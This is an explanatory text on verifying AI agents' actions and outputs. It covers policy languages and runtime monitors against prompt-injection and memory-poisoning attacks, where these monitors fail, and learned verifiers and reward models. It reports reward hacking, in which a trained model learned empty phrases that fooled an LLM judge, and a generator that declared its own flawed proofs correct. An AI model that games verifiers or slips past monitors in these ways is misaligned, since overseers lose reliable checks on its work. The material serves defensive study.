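Companies usually write such policies in a dedicated language instead of burying them in the agent's code. One example is Cedar, from Amazon Web Services. In Cedar, the shop's refund rule and its ban on second refunds might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { (resource.days <= 30 && resource.unopened)
       || resource.defective };

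forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { resource.refunded };
```

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. So if a shop forgets to write a policy that covers deleting orders, Cedar denies any request to delete one.

Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. If an order's record has no `refunded` field, the `forbid` policy above fails, Cedar ignores it, and the second refund goes through. The shop can prevent this by adding "and not already refunded" to the `permit` policy. If the field is missing, Cedar then ignores the `permit` policy as well and denies the refund.

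Cedar can also translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which can check whether a rewritten policy is equivalent to the original, just as it can compare two translations of the refund rule. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for this method to be sound and complete.

Cedar applies whatever policy the shop wrote, so it has no false accept rate of its own. Its designers proved properties of its design in Lean, and *Cedar* (2024) reports that it performs far better than OpenFGA and Rego, two other open-source policy languages.

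*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language made for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can run before a bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a verified family member, and make the agent ask the user to confirm if not. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Unlike Cedar, AgentSpec lets an action proceed when no rule applies, so a forgotten case leads to a false accept instead of a false reject.

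Newer systems use more of an agent's history. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, whose rules can depend on which model call produced a message or which approvals led to an action. *ActGov* (2026) condenses the history and the proposed call into a small set of records and runs the tool only if the policy allows those records. The same records always give the same verdict, but the policy can't use anything the records omit.

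### Policies that a model writes

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy. The model turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and writes a contract for that function. The system tests the function and then uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, to try to prove that it meets the contract. All of this happens before the agent starts work. When the agent proposes an action, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data, and the system runs the function to allow or deny the action.

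The proof covers only the function, not the extraction of the arguments. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm that the contract expresses what the user wanted.

Researchers tested VeriGuard on attacks that use planted instructions, poisoned memories and similar methods to make agents misuse their tools. No attack succeeded against VeriGuard or against a simpler guardrail that asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before formal verification was added. These results therefore give little evidence that the proofs prevented attacks. Agents did finish more of their legitimate tasks under VeriGuard than under the simpler guardrail. With Claude Sonnet 4, they finished 85.1%, compared with 68.3%.

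The monitor's response to a violation affects both safety and task completion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task stopped every attack, but agents finished no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call also stopped every attack, and agents finished 44.6% of their tasks. Explaining the violation and asking for a new plan raised completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could still act unsafely. Combining the explanation with the block stopped every attack, and agents finished 63.3% of their tasks.

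### What the checks stop and what they cost

The results in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The last row covers a monitor that uses a small language model to judge each call.

| System and test | Violations | Legitimate work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Hazardous tasks carried out fell from as much as 79% in some categories to 0% | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Milliseconds |
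| VeriGuard, web tasks with GPT-4o | Blocked 99% | About 9% of its blocks were mistaken | A model call to extract arguments |
| VeriGuard, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 | Successful attacks fell from 49.9% to 0% | Tasks completed fell from 89.0% to 85.1% | A model call to extract arguments |
| Ray's learned monitor | Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4% | Tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0% | A model call to judge the action |

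AgentSpec's perfect score on the robot tasks is weak evidence that it would catch new hazards, because the researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught about 71% of the hazards.

In AgentSpec's tests on computer code, an agent given risky instructions tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the intended fault. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

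Ray's learned monitor is for policies that depend on meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Ordinary code can look up the recipient, but a model has to judge whether the text contains personal information. The monitor in the table stopped most attacks partly by blocking 78% of all calls. A more permissive one blocked 12% of calls, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

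Blocking an action also changes what an agent does next. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without the stricter monitor, the monitor prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was in use. Replaying recorded calls through a monitor would not reveal this effect, so developers need to test the agent and monitor together.

Monitors can sometimes help agents complete a larger share of their tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found this with small Python checks on a call's arguments and the database. The checks stopped mistakes that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

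### The conditions of the guarantee

If a monitor correctly enforces a safety property, no sequence of accepted calls can violate that property, whatever the agent proposes. This guarantee depends on several conditions outside the policy.

Every relevant action has to pass through the monitor, a requirement known as complete mediation. The shop's monitor checks `issue_refund`, but the agent might also be able to grant store credit through a database command. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one. *guardscope* (2026) measures which agent actions such controls check, and describes gateways that intercept network traffic between an agent's software and its tools. Such a gateway can't check a command that runs locally without crossing that network. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor or its records.

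For the check to work, the arguments have to describe what the call will do. `issue_refund(1182, 40)` is easy to check if the tool pays $40 for order 1182 and does nothing else. A tool that runs any command is much harder to check, because its only argument is text that could make it do almost anything. VeriGuard adds another risk, since the model that extracts the arguments could misread an amount. Designers can reduce both risks by giving agents narrow tools and taking the arguments directly from the call.

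The relevant facts must not change between the check and the action. Suppose two agents handle the same complaint and both request a refund. If the monitor checks both requests before either payment goes through, it counts zero previous refunds each time and allows both, so the shop pays twice. The monitor can prevent this time-of-check error by checking the count and reserving the refund in one indivisible step, so that the reservation is already recorded when it checks the second request.

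A payment that times out raises a similar problem, because the timeout may not show whether the money left. If the monitor releases the reservation, a second attempt could pay twice. If it keeps the reservation, it may block a refund that the customer never received. To guarantee "never pay twice", it has to keep the reservation until someone confirms that the first payment failed.

Finally, the policy has to cover harm that comes from a series of individually permitted steps. A limit of $50 per refund allows three refunds of $40 for the same kettle. The shop needs a limit on the total, which the monitor can enforce by checking that

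amount already refunded + new refund ≤ price paid.

This also allows several partial refunds, which the ban on second refunds would block. Ray uses such counters to limit how much an agent can transfer to each recipient in a day.

Data can also leak through a series of steps. In an example from *Tether* (2026), a simple Cedar policy lets an agent upload a report file based on the file's name. But the agent could first copy a confidential list of servers into that file. A policy that keeps track of earlier actions can forbid the upload after such a copy until the agent has rewritten the file. This rule can be exact if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing, but only approximate if it has a general command-line tool.

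More expressive policies are also harder to check for mistakes. Ray proves that if a policy language has two counters that can go both up and down, no algorithm can always determine whether a policy would ever block anything. An algorithm can always determine this if counters only rise and policies compare them with fixed limits. Such a language can still express spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

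## Scoring outputs with learned verifiers

Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle leaked, and the shop's model drafts this reply: "Refund of $40 approved. Next time, read the manual." The refund is due and the amount is right, so a logic solver and a payment monitor would both accept the reply. The shop still wouldn't want to send it because it is rude, and nobody can write a formula for rudeness that those tools could check.

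The shop can use a learned verifier instead. Its staff could mark old replies as acceptable or not, and the shop could train a model to predict those marks. The marked replies are then the specification, and nobody can read them the way a manager can read d ≤ 30. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a programmatic check as "checked rather than predicted", whereas a learned verifier only predicts whether a reply is acceptable.

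A system can use the score to accept or reject each output against a threshold, or to rank several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one. Ranking always selects an output, even if every candidate is wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats thresholding and ranking as separate tasks.

### Scoring the answer or the steps

An outcome reward model learns from whether solutions reach the right final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one for grade-school math:

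1. They trained a generator to write solutions.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem.
3. They labeled a solution y = 1 if its final answer matched the known answer, and y = 0 otherwise.
4. They trained the verifier to read a problem and a solution and output a score s between 0 and 1 that minimizes the squared error (s − y)².

This target makes the score an estimate of the probability that a solution is labeled 1. Suppose the verifier can't distinguish between ten solutions, seven of which are labeled 1. If it gives them all the score s, the average squared error is 0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s², which is smallest at s = 0.7. Another common target, cross-entropy, is −log s for a solution labeled 1 and −log(1 − s) for one labeled 0. Its average is also smallest at s = 0.7, and Cobbe and colleagues found that switching to it made a negligible difference.

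The score estimates how often similar training solutions had a final answer that matched the reference, not whether the reasoning is sound. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, so a solution that does this gets the label 1 even though the method is invalid.

A process reward model scores each step. For Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, mostly stopping at the first mistake. The verifier reads the problem and the solution up to the end of step t and predicts the label ℓₜ. Training minimizes

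−Σ log p(ℓₜ | problem, steps 1 to t).

A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is acceptable. The crossed-out sixes should now get a low score because a labeler would mark that step negative. The product also penalizes length, so four steps at 0.97 each give 0.89, while twenty give 0.54.

Both methods worked well for their time. With 100 candidates per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator and its outcome verifier slightly outperformed a model about 30 times as large that had no verifier. Lightman and colleagues tested a much stronger generator on recent science and math exams, with 100 candidate solutions per question. The process verifier chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote on the final answer. The two verifiers had different training data, but scoring steps also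 worked better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of verifier on the same solutions.

### From human labels to written critiques

Paying people to label each step is expensive, so later projects generated the labels automatically. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the usual method. A model continues the solution several times from each step (eight in the paper's experiments), and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer.

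A step label based on continuations measures how often they succeed, not whether the step itself is correct. A correct first step on a very hard problem gets a low label because most continuations fail, while a wrong step that the model usually corrects gets a high one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that human labels mark whether a step is correct, which need not show whether the solution is on the right path. Anyone who uses a process reward model needs to know which kind of label it was trained on. Newer work takes step labels from formal verification tools.

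Generative verifiers write a critique before they judge. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to examine a solution in writing and then answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over K critiques:

score = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | problem, solution, critique k).

In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off those two for bundling. The proposed solution prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, so it gives his savings as $42 instead of $34. A conventional reward model scored this wrong solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the bundle's price, found the error and scored the solution 0.0015.

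A critique can contain errors too, which is one reason to average several. It also only partly explains the verdict, since a verifier can base a correct verdict on a fabricated reason. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains generative verifiers in three formats: a single verdict, a verdict on every step, or a written rationale before each step's verdict.

The easiest option to set up is a language model prompted as a judge, which needs no training for the task. The prompt may include a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). A rubric for the shop might award one point each for answering the customer's question, stating what happens next and not blaming the customer. The shop can see which criterion a reply failed, but the score still depends on the model's judgment of what counts as blame. In the 2024 tests by Zhang and colleagues, prompted judges did worse on reasoning problems than trained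 verifiers.

| Type | Source of the labels | What a high score predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Comparison with known answers | The final answer matches |
| Process reward model, human labels | People who read each step | A labeler would find no mistake |
| Process reward model, automatic labels | Continuations from each step | The generator will finish correctly from here |
| Generative verifier | Known answers, with written critiques | Most critiques would end in "Yes" |
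| Prompted judge | None for this task | The model would approve, given this prompt |

### A trained verifier for informal proofs

A proof in ordinary English often has no final answer to compare with a reference, and translating it into Lean may take a lot of work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative verifier to grade such proofs against a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

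Mathematicians graded a first set of model-written proofs. The verifier then learned by trial and error, earning a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for predicting grade s′ when the expert had given s. The grades it learns to give aren't probabilities. If experts would give a certain kind of proof a 1 in 60% of cases and a 0 in the rest, predicting 1 earns 0.6 on average, predicting 0.5 earns 0.5, and predicting 0 earns 0.4. The verifier therefore learns to answer 1, which doesn't reflect the 40% chance of a fatal flaw.

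The reward had a second weakness. A verifier that gave a bad proof the right grade received the full reward even if the errors it listed didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed errors were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades.

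In the last two rounds of training, the models produced all the new labels. The system wrote many critiques of each proof and used the meta-verifier to check the errors they reported. A proof got a grade of 1 if no critique found a real error. The paper reports that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no rate of agreement.

To solve contest problems, the system started with 64 candidate proofs, checked each 64 times and revised the best ones. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

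The system's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it solved fully, and on the others it usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that a learned verifier can grade contest proofs, but the three contests contain only 24 problems, and the paper doesn't report how often a flawed proof passes all 64 checks. If the verifier had an independent 90% chance of missing a flaw on each check, the flaw would go undetected in about one in 850 proofs, but a flaw that the verifier never recognizes would go undetected however many checks were run.

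### Why a score of 0.9 is no guarantee

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often outputs are right, so that 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are right. Suppose the shop's verifier scores ten replies, and a manager then reads them all:

| Score | Replies | Acceptable replies predicted | Acceptable replies found | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 20% |

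The scores predict seven acceptable replies, but the manager finds four. If the shop sends every reply that scores at least 0.8, it sends five, and two of them are bad. Six of the ten replies are bad, so the false accept rate is 2/6, or 33%. The shop also holds back one of the four good replies, so the false reject rate is 1/4, or 25%.

The shop can recalibrate by reading 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.5 as 0.2. The average squared error between score and result then falls from 0.29 to 0.20. But the replies are still in the same order, so a threshold between the two groups lets the same two bad replies through. Recalibration helps the shop judge how much to trust the verifier, but it doesn't make the verifier better at distinguishing good replies from bad ones. If a verifier gave all ten replies a score of 0.4, it would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but the shop couldn't use its scores to choose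 among them.

Ten replies are also too few to draw a conclusion. Even if 90% of replies with a score of 0.9 were acceptable, a sample of five such replies would contain three or fewer acceptable ones about 8% of the time. A reliable bound requires more labeled samples and some statistics.

A verifier can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one kind of input. Suppose it scores five refund replies at 0.9 for every warranty reply it scores at 0.9. If 98% of those refund replies and 50% of those warranty replies are acceptable, the overall share of acceptable replies is exactly 90%, which matches the score. If warranty questions become more common after a product recall, that share falls below 90% even though the verifier hasn't changed.

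Measurements on process reward models show both faults. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that their scores consistently overestimated the chance of success, and by more when a weaker model wrote the solutions or when the problems came from AIME, a difficult math contest. A score that predicts whether the generator will finish correctly can't be right for both a strong generator and a weak one. Recalibration removed most of the bias. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also improved calibration substantially, but only for models whose scores already ranked solutions reliably.

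A verifier's score can also depend on both the answer and how easy the task is. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied a verifier that scores attempted software fixes on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that the agents solved more often also had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.59. A correct fix outscored an incorrect one about 79% of the time when the two came from anywhere in the benchmark, but 75% of the time when both were for the same task. The second figure matters more when choosing among several fixes for one bug.

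### Combining weak verifiers

Some tests of judges supply a reference answer, so the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two such benchmarks, VerifyBench and its harder version. A runtime verifier usually has no reference answer, since a system that had one could return it.

When there is no reference, one remedy is to combine many weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and prompted judges. Weaver turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones.

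Suppose half of all answers are right. Verifier A accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while verifier B accepts 60% and 50%. When A accepts an answer and B rejects it, a simple vote is tied. If their errors are independent, this split occurs for 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of right answers and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of wrong ones, so such an answer is right with probability 36/(36 + 15), or about 71%.

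Calculating these weights normally requires many labeled answers. Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. It uses labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the generator is right. The method assumes that verifiers err independently of one another, both on right answers and on wrong ones. If two verifiers share a bias, they agree more often, and the method can overestimate their accuracy.

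In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and each method picked one. The last column shows the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was right, which is the highest score any selection method could reach.

| Benchmark | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
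| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the distance to the last column the generation-verification gap. It averaged 19.7 points with majority voting and 4.2 with Weaver. The weights mattered, because an unweighted average of the scores from ten highly rated reward models gave 69.1%, worse than a majority vote. Weaver's largest remaining gap, 8.9 points, was on GPQA Diamond, where the generator was also weakest.

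Running dozens of large models on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's performance while using a tiny fraction of the compute for verification. They trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks, so a shop couldn't assume that it would work on customer emails.

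### Answers that fool a judge

A language model used as a judge can accept an answer with no content. Zhao and colleagues found this when they used one to judge another model's answers during training. The judge was given the question and the correct answer each time, but it kept rewarding short, empty phrases, so the other model stopped solving problems and began to produce those phrases instead.

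The researchers then tried ten such content-free responses on a range of judges. These are the false accept rates on a set of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The last column matters more when someone is trying to cheat, because a cheater can repeat whichever response works best. Newer models may resist these particular responses, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a capable model is a safe judge. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones. Asking for reasoning before the verdict, or taking a majority vote of several verdicts, didn't reliably help.

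Training judges on examples of the problem helped. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The paper describes the resulting judges as nearly immune. The smaller one accepted none of the ten responses on the set of questions in the table, and its agreement with human judgments on ordinary answers remained high. But on another benchmark, the larger one still accepted one of the responses 5.1% of the time.

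A team can also use an ordinary program to reject empty or very short replies before they reach the judge. Both remedies address a known class of attack, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training a model directly on a learned verifier's scores can lead it to exploit other quirks that raise the score without improving the reasoning.

Judges also have biases that don't require an attacker. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list three from earlier research, without giving rates:

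- Position bias: a judge that compares two answers may favor one because of where it appears. The shop can run each comparison in both orders and discard any preference that changes.
- Length bias: a reward model may prefer longer answers. The shop can pad some replies with repetition and see whether their scores rise.
- Self-preference: a judge may favor text from its own model. The shop can compare its scores with human ratings for replies from several models.

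A judge from another company may reduce self-preference but can still make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that, in a test on MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

### When judging is easier than generating

Unlike every other kind of verifier, learned verifiers can assess properties nobody knows how to formalize, such as relevance, tone and the soundness of an informal argument. For the rude kettle reply, the practical alternatives to a learned verifier are a human reader or no check.

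The case for learned verifiers also rests on the idea that judging is easier than generating. Cobbe and colleagues assumed this in 2021 without measuring it directly, and later results support it for some tasks. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a verifier built on a 9-billion-parameter model chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to grade-school math problems, raising the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. Weaver's 15.5-point lead over majority voting is stronger evidence, because it can't be explained by the generator's most frequent answer usually being right.

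Judging an output is easier than producing it when the output includes enough detail to reveal its mistakes. In Tim's case, the verifier only had to recalculate the price of two subscriptions. If the solution had been just "$42", the verifier would have had to solve the whole problem.

The advantage also shrinks when a model judges its own work. Shao and colleagues asked their generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response. It tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They reduced the problem by rewarding accurate self-assessment during training. Asking a model to double-check its answer without such training probably won't achieve the same result.

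When problems are very hard, so few candidate answers are right that even a judge with a small false accept rate can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Weaver had trouble on problems from AIMO 2024, a math competition, for this reason.

A learned verifier also can't check a claim against facts it doesn't have. A model given only "Refund of $40 approved" can't determine whether the kettle cost $40. The shop can check the price exactly in its order database, so a learned score adds nothing there.

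Reliable labels are hard to get for tone. Even in mathematics, where steps are right or wrong, Lightman and colleagues accepted labelers who agreed with the researchers on as few as 75% of the screening questions. Two managers may disagree far more often about whether a reply is too blunt, and no database can show which of them is right. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 therefore means that the people who labeled the examples would probably approve of the reply, though the customer who receives it may not.

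## Resampling until a verifier accepts

When a verifier rejects an output, the system can sample another from the model. A model that solves a task three times in ten has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. But the user receives only the answer the verifier accepts, so the benefit of resampling depends on the verifier's errors as well as on the model.

### The success formula

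Take a single task. Let p be the solve rate, the chance that one attempt is right. Let τ be the true-accept rate, the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, and f the false accept rate. The system draws attempts until the verifier accepts one, and abstains if it has accepted none after N attempts. Each attempt has three possible results:

- It is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = τp.
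- It is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability f(1 − p).
- The verifier rejects it, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + f(1 − p).

The system succeeds on attempt k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 attempts and attempt k is right and accepted. If the attempts are independent, this has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding these probabilities for k = 1 to N gives

success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

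The first factor, a/s, is the chance that an accepted answer is right, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of success therefore approaches a/s, the precision ceiling, but never exceeds it. Iyengar proves that the formula also holds if the system draws all N attempts first and then picks one of the accepted answers at random.

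The table shows the chance of success for a verifier with τ = 0.95.

| Solve rate p | False accept rate f | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 28.5% | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.8% | 21% | 58% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.8% | 22% | 62% | 100% |

In the first row, resampling also increases the number of wrong answers that reach the user. With one attempt, the system returns a wrong answer 7% of the time and abstains 64.5% of the time. With five attempts, it returns a wrong answer about 18% of the time and abstains 11% of the time.

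Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by a gives another form of the ceiling:

ceiling = 1 / (1 + (f/τ) × (1 − p)/p).

The ceiling is lower for harder tasks, and the verifier affects it only through the ratio f/τ. Halving the true-accept rate therefore lowers the ceiling as much as doubling the false-accept rate. With a sound verifier, f is zero and the ceiling is 100% for any task the model can solve at all. False rejects then only increase the number of attempts needed. At p = 0.05, a system with a sound verifier needs 62 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

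Soundness matters less when the budget is small. After five attempts, the last two rows of the table differ by less than half a percentage point. Iyengar shows that the loss from false accepts is at most N × f, so a verifier with a low false accept rate performs almost as well as a sound one unless the number of attempts is large.

### Weaker models and stronger models

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured precision ceilings for models that write short Python programs. Their verifier was the original tests from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They used the larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites to identify wrong programs that passed. They collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

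Weaker models had lower ceilings. In many cases, the ceiling was below the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved in a single attempt, so the weaker model could not have caught up through any amount of resampling against those tests.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this as a higher rate of false positives in weaker models, by which they mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In contrast, Iyengar calculated the false accept rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, for 17 models on HumanEval+ and found that it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

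Both findings can be true because stronger models are right more often. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 28% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

A stronger model probably makes subtler mistakes, such as code that fails only on empty lists, so a small set of tests catches fewer of them. A false accept rate measured on one model's outputs therefore may not apply to its successor's.

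Reward models have a similar problem, but unlike a set of tests, they have a threshold that can be adjusted to correct it. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers.

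### When to stop trying

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses C points, and abstaining scores 0. On a single task with known rates, an accepted answer has the same expected value whichever attempt produced it. The system should therefore keep sampling until the verifier accepts an answer if that value is positive, and abstain from the start if it is negative.

A real system doesn't know how hard a task is, but each rejection is evidence that it is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. For C = 1, these values give:

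| Attempt, if the verifier rejected all earlier ones | Chance that the task is hard | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% | +0.45 |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% | +0.07 |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% | −0.06 |

The system should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. It should stop after one attempt if C = 2 and make no attempts if C = 10.

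The measured results showed the same pattern. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. At higher penalties it was sometimes zero. When the penalty was low, the best limit varied a lot between models, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The models are old, but the reasoning applies to any imperfect verifier used on a mix of easy and hard tasks.

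### Voting and shared mistakes

Majority voting samples many answers and returns the most common one, so it needs no separate verifier. It works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over 1,000 attempts is almost always wrong.

Iyengar compares voting with coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is right. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, coverage for Llama 3 8B reached 98% with thousands of attempts per problem, while majority voting stayed near 43%. For most of the problems that voting got wrong, the model had produced a right answer at least once.

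Coverage grows more slowly than the average solve rate suggests. The model solved these problems 27% of the time on average. If each problem had that solve rate, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured rates for individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B produced a gain of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the gain of about 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

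Judges share mistakes too. For example, a third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight judges. When judges share mistakes, asking more of them can make an accepted answer less reliable.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that one judge call accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k calls accepts. Since the precision ceiling depends on the ratio of false accepts to true accepts, k calls lower it exactly when

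Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

In an example from the paper, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of fooling a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single judge call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of the first group, or about 60%. If the judges always accept 90% of right answers and always reject the other 10%, extra calls don't change the true-accept rate. At a solve rate of 0.4, majority voting therefore lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 56% to 50%.

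Real judges gave different results on two benchmarks. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Change from one judge call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
| Questions on which the ceiling moved | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Effect on success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

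On MATH-500, the extra calls met the condition for harm, but the main loss was the money spent on them. On GPQA, the extra calls were worthwhile, especially when the system had many candidates.

Because no fixed rule worked in every setting, Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT. It uses a small set of labeled attempts to estimate solve rates, verifier errors and how strongly the errors are correlated. It then decides which models to sample, how many attempts to make and how much checking to do. In each setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting.

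When a software agent had only one attempt at each problem, filtering its fixes through a learned verifier with a fixed threshold lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes.

SPLIT counts abstaining and returning a wrong answer as equal failures. That suits a benchmark, but for a shop, telling a customer that a person will reply is much better than promising the wrong refund. The shop would need to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions before using such a plan.

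### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N selection ranks N candidates by a learned verifier's score and returns the top one. As N grows, the chance that the returned answer is right approaches the share of right answers among the highest-scoring candidates, rather than among all accepted candidates.

In Iyengar's tests, selecting among candidates by Weaver's combined score gave correct answers to 86% to 93% of MATH-500 questions, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting candidates with judges. On GPQA, selecting by Weaver's score gave only about 43% correct, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call per candidate.

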